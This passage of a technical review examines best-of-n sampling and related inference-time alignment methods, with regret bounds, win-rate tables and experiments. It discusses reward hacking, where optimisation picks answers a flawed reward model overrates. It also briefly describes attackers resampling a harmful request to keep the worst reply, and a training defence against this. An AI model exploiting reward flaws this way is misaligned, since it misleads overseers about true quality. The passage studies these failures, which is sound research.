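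On summaries, with n = 100 and a separate, larger reward model used for scoring, best-of-n again performed best. The variational method beat PPO when the models sampled conservatively and roughly tied with it when they sampled more freely. BoNBoN did badly in the freer setting. Each group's method did better in that group's own comparison, so it is unclear which imitates best-of-n better, but in Amini and colleagues' tests none of the trained models matched best-of-n itself.

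### Training a model that will be used with best-of-n

All these methods assume that the finished model will generate one answer per prompt. In *InfAlign*, another paper with Beirami as last author, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the model will be used with best-of-n, so training should aim at the quality of the best answer, not the average one. They apply best-of-n to both the trained model and the reference model, and maximise the rate at which the trained model's selected answer beats the reference model's, minus the usual KL penalty.

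They prove that ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning can solve this problem, provided that it uses a suitably transformed reward. The ideal transformation depends on the policy that results from it, which makes it impractical to compute for a real language model. But best-of-n depends only on percentiles, so they could search for good transformations in a toy model whose answers are just numbers between 0 and 1. The resulting recipe has four steps:

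1. Before training, draw 100 answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. During training, replace each new answer's reward with its percentile $u$ among those 100, which is an estimate of the calibrated reward.
3. Transform the percentile into $e^{10u}$.
4. Run PPO on the transformed reward.

The exponential transformation gives the most weight to improvements near the top of the range. With $e^{10u}$, moving from the 90th percentile to the 100th raises the transformed reward 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. This suits best-of-4, which usually discards middling answers. In the toy model, $e^{10u}$ was almost as good as the numerically optimised transformation for best-of-4, and $e^{5u}$ was almost as good for best-of-2.

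With PaLM 2-S models and a larger PaLM 2 model as judge, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The helpfulness gain in particular is modest, because these are the largest gaps along the curves and the judge's choices match human preferences only about 77% of the time. The advantage was larger at n = 32.

Training a model to improve the worst of several replies, rather than the best, gives a defence against an attacker who repeats a harmful request many times and keeps the worst reply. For this case Balashankar and colleagues use $-e^{-10u}$, which concentrates training on the lowest-scoring replies. It raised the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%.

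### Beirami's argument about GRPO

Calibration helped even without best-of-n. PPO trained on plain percentiles had a better tradeoff curve than the competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a similar one on summaries. One likely reason is that raw rewards mean different things for different prompts. A one-point difference may separate a median answer from an excellent one on one prompt and hardly matter on another.

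In August 2025 Beirami used this result to explain the success of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt during training and scores each answer relative to its group. On 9 August he wrote that "the main ingredient that led to GRPO's performance leap is the calibration". Ten days later he wrote more cautiously that GRPO "arguably" does a form of calibration. He argued that computing percentiles in advance gives the same benefit with less computation, since one set of answers can be reused for every pass through the data and every training run. In Balashankar and colleagues' experiments, with 80 passes through the data, this advance computation took about 29% of the training time.

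The experiments test the argument by using best-of-n as the yardstick. Its curve shows how much further reinforcement learning could improve the model, and both GRPO and PPO with percentiles come close to it. However, to keep the number of scored answers equal, the test used a restricted version of GRPO that drew its groups from a fixed model instead of the one being trained and made only two passes through the data.

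This is decent evidence that calibration helps and can be done in advance. Showing that calibration is GRPO's main ingredient would require running GRPO without it. The test also used helpfulness scores, whereas GRPO was introduced for mathematics, where an answer is often either right or wrong. With such rewards, a right answer's percentile is always exactly 0.5 above a wrong one's, so calibrating by percentile changes little beyond the effective strength of the KL penalty. Scaling each group to the same spread, as Beirami describes GRPO, makes the gap depend on the prompt's difficulty. It is 2 when half the answers are right and 3.3 when a tenth are.

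## When does best-of-n stop being a good yardstick?

The near-optimality results assume that the reward model ranks answers correctly. When it doesn't, increasing n can lower true quality while the measured win rate keeps rising, even if the reward model misranks very few answers.

Suppose each individual answer is very improbable, and one reference answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes it worse than all the rest. The reward model gives these flawed answers its highest scores but ranks everything else correctly.

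| n | KL (nats) | Flawed answers returned | Win rate by reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 3.2% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 12% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 0.999 | 0.37 |

The true win rate peaks near n = 32. At the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, the theoretically optimal policy also returns a flawed answer 63% of the time. Best-of-n still matches the optimal policy, but that policy is optimal for the wrong reward.

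### The case against large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by average true reward. Their "regret" is how far a method falls short of some good policy $\pi^*$ on that measure. It depends on $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's answers, and on coverage:

$$C = E_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

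Suppose the reference policy is correct one time in 20, and $\pi^*$ gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. Then C is 20. A high C means the reference policy rarely gives the desired answers.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n has a regret of at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

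More draws make it more likely that the candidates include a good answer, which shrinks $C/n$. They also include more of the rare answers on which the reward model may be badly wrong, so $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ grows. Even with the best n, the regret can be as large as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ when C is small. No method can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, but Huang and colleagues show that this bound is achievable. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and C near 1, the two levels are 0.01 and 0.001. Both are worst cases, with reward errors chosen to cause the most regret.

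Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. The algorithm draws N answers, sets the cutoff $\lambda$ so that their average weight is 1, and then goes through a batch of answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, instead of exponentially as in the tilted policy, and extra draws don't make the selection any harsher. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as probable as before. In the example above, flawed answers would stay at or below 1.1% however many draws the method used.

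The experiments support the warning about large n better than they support the new method. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics with 8,192 sampled answers per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. The new method had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the new method, because it used that method's best $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

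### The reply from win rate

Block, a co-author of that paper, has since co-written a defence of best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average true reward is often the wrong target. People usually judge open-ended answers by comparing two of them, and developers train reward models on those comparisons. A numerical true reward may then have no clear meaning beyond the ranking it implies.

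They therefore measure regret in win rate against the reference policy. For the reward model's error they use $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, roughly the chance that it misjudges which of two reference answers is better. (In the example, this is about 0.002.) They prove that best-of-n's regret is at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

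Here $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of $\pi^*$'s probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's, which about M draws cannot reproduce. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only draws and scores answers from the reference policy can beat a well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. This result assumes that no single answer has a positive probability, which is a reasonable approximation for long text.

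The two papers are compatible because Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers with large rewards, and missing those barely changes a win rate. Sriraman and Block show that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

Their defence depends on choosing n well, though, and the right n depends on an error rate that nobody knows for a given prompt. The bound is also useful only if the reward model is accurate. The full reward model in the controlled-decoding experiments agreed with human preferences on 71% of test pairs. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the labels, but if all of it were reward model error, $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ would be larger than 1 at n = 4. The bound would then be uninformative, because no win rate can fall by more than 1.

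If the opponent is a different, stronger model, as in many public benchmarks, the error term is also multiplied by the largest ratio of the opponent's probability to the reference policy's probability for any answer. If the opponent makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for that answer is about 145.

To increase the number of draws safely, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers, keeping the top N/M, and returning one of those at random. With M = 32, flawed answers in the example level off at 3.2% and the true win rate at about 0.95, even with a million draws. They expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method where this safeguard isn't needed.

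### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also draws n answers, but it picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{s\hat r}$. At s = 0 every answer has the same chance, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If s = 8 and four answers have percentiles of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the top one has a 67% chance of being picked and the next a 30% chance. With s fixed, increasing n brings the method closer to the tilted policy with $\beta = 1/s$. For s = 8 and percentile rewards, the measured win rate levels off at 0.875 and the share of flawed answers at 0.8%.

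Aminian and colleagues prove that the average true reward under soft best-of-n falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_s}\left(\sqrt{\hat C} + \sqrt{C^*}\right) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1 + \frac{\hat C - 1}{n}\right)} + \frac{\log C^*}{s}$$

$C^*$ is one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a truly best answer, and $\hat C$ is one divided by its probability of giving an answer that the reward model ranks highest. The error $\varepsilon_s$ is close to the mean squared error when s is small and approaches the largest squared error on any answer as s grows. A softer choice therefore gives less weight to the reward model's worst mistake, but the last term makes the bound looser. With a perfect reward model, ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

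These are upper limits on the shortfall, so a lower limit for soft best-of-n does not prove that it does better. The limits are also very loose. Rewards in the paper's numerical example run from 0 to 1, so the real shortfall cannot exceed 1. But with 256 draws and a best answer that the reference policy gives 5% of the time, the limit is about 9.3 for best-of-n and never below 5 for the soft version.

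The experiments are more persuasive. Aminian and colleagues gave adversarial prompts to a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and had GPT-4o judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n and soft selection reduced the damage, although all scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. Soft selection performed about as well as InferenceTimePessimism and was easier to tune. However, Aminian and colleagues computed percentiles from 256 answers to each prompt, so copying their setup requires generating 256 answers even to choose among four.

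Overall, this paper by Beirami and co-authors favours best-of-n when the reward model is accurate and soft selection when it isn't.

Another remedy is to combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including Beirami, found that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging scores can cancel mistakes that differ between models, but if every model overrates the same flawed answers, best-of-n will still pick them. Beirami therefore knew about the problem well before 2026. He and his colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that best-of-n has strong tradeoff curves.

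Large n looks especially poor in Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*. Their method, QAlign, starts with one answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \cdot \frac{\text{old length}}{\text{new length}}\right)$$

Repeating this many times produces answers from the tilted policy, and QAlign returns the most common final answer among them. More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, whereas in best-of-n it changes the target. Under Faria and Smith's approximation, which assumes normally distributed rewards, going from 16 draws to 1,024 has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

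They compared the methods on five benchmarks, using an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 samples per question:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.5% |
| Weighted majority vote | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |

The plain majority vote doesn't use the reward model, yet it beat best-of-n by almost nine points. This is strong evidence against best-of-1,024 with an ordinary reward model, but weaker evidence about small n, because best-of-n's accuracy had peaked at a lower budget. With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, best-of-n led QAlign for a while before declining. QAlign's lead also comes partly from voting, which best-of-n doesn't do.

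### Paying by the draw

Best-of-n always pays for n answers, even if the first is excellent. Rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing only until an answer's score reaches a threshold. If a reference answer passes with probability $w$, Beirami and colleagues show that the method needs $1/w$ draws on average and has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. When individual answers are very improbable, it compares with best-of-n like this:

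| Win rate | Average draws, rewind-and-repeat | KL (nats) | Draws, best-of-n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1.61 | 9 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 3.91 | 99 | 3.61 |

At high win rates, rewind-and-repeat needs about half as many draws as best-of-n, and the extra KL divergence never exceeds 0.31 nats. Beirami and colleagues concede this computational advantage. They leave open how to balance computation, reward and KL divergence, but suggest that combining the two methods might do it.

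The average doesn't reflect some practical drawbacks. To get a win rate of 0.80, rewind-and-repeat needs more than four draws on 13% of prompts, and it has to make them one after another, while best-of-n can generate all its answers at once. The threshold also has to suit the prompt, because a score that most answers to an easy question reach might be impossible on a hard one, and the method would then never stop.

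Unlike best-of-n, training uses a lot of compute once and then needs only one draw per prompt. Faria and Smith estimate that training the Tülu model on preference pairs takes about $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A model of this size uses roughly 16 billion operations per token. For 300-token answers, best-of-4 with a reward model of the same size therefore uses about $3.4 \times 10^{13}$ more operations per prompt than a single answer. Training uses less compute overall after about half a million prompts.

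These costs are a good reason not to serve best-of-n to millions of users. They matter less when a lab uses it as a yardstick, running it on a few hundred test prompts to see how much improvement a trained model has missed.

### Does KL divergence measure the damage?

Beirami and colleagues cite earlier experiments and a theoretical analysis to support the premise that low KL divergence preserves a model's other abilities, but they don't test any abilities themselves.

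KL divergence provides a weak guarantee. If the reference policy succeeds at a task 90% of the time, a policy 0.64 nats away could succeed only 45% of the time on the same prompts. A failure that the reference policy makes once in a million answers could occur in 6% of them. Best-of-4 has the same KL divergence but would succeed at least 66% of the time. Best-of-n never makes any answer more than n times as probable, so with best-of-4 the rare failure would occur at most four times in a million. For a compliance team worried about rare disasters, n is more informative than the KL divergence.

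Measuring drift by this largest increase in any answer's probability would change the ranking of methods. With unlimited draws, Sriraman and Block's safeguard produces the same policy as rewind-and-repeat. If no answer may become more than 32 times as probable, that policy reaches a measured win rate of 0.984, compared with 0.970 for best-of-32. Best-of-n is the better of the two when drift is measured by KL divergence, so its near-optimality depends partly on the choice of measure.

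Huang and colleagues fault KL regularisation itself. They note that when the reward model is imperfect, the tilted policy can miss their best guarantee no matter how $\beta$ is set, because it can make some answers exponentially more probable. Their method instead penalises the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and therefore penalises large increases much more heavily.

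Win rate has a flaw too, since it ignores how much better or worse each answer is. A policy that makes 99 answers in 100 slightly better and the other one disastrous has a win rate of about 0.99. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about average reward. Their argument for win rate is convincing for chat and creative writing, where preferences are all there is to measure. It is much less convincing when mistakes cause damage, such as a deleted database.

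### Checked answers and agents

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. The reward is then 1 or 0, and if ties are broken at random, best-of-n is exactly optimal because it raises the total probability of the correct answers while keeping their relative proportions, just as the tilted policy does. Huang and colleagues give a similar reason for best-of-n's good results in their tests, where answers counted as right or wrong. They expect a larger gap between methods if graders also judge the reasoning.

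Best-of-n is wasteful when each answer can be checked as it is drawn. If the model is right a quarter of the time, best-of-16 returns a correct answer 99% of the time. Stopping at the first correct answer, with a limit of 16 tries, gives exactly the same distribution of answers but takes only about four draws on average.

A more serious limit is that best-of-n is a poor yardstick for how well a method teaches a model something new, as harder problems show. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million tries, best-of-1,000 solves it about 0.1% of the time. A model that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from the reference policy on that prompt. A large divergence is then a sign that training has worked, and a comparison restricted to small divergences would leave out the models that had learned the most. Best-of-n is still a good yardstick for how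 well a method brings out what the model can already do.

The comparison is even harder to make for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2025, Beirami named improving agents' workflows as the field's new focus. This may mean adding a search tool, rewriting the instructions or changing the order of the steps. None of these changes the model's weights, and there may be no natural reference policy from which to measure drift.

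Drift also accumulates over steps, as it does in blockwise selection. Choosing the best of four options at each of 50 steps allows a total KL divergence of up to 32 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four complete runs. Doing four complete runs is practical when the agent works on a disposable copy of some code, but an agent that sends emails or moves money can't do the job four times and keep the best result.

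The goal may be different too. In July 2025 Beirami invited people building agents and "chasing 95%+ production-ready reliability" to compare notes. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, each step has to work about 99.7% of the time for the whole task to succeed 95% of the time. A win rate against the original model doesn't show whether an agent meets that standard.
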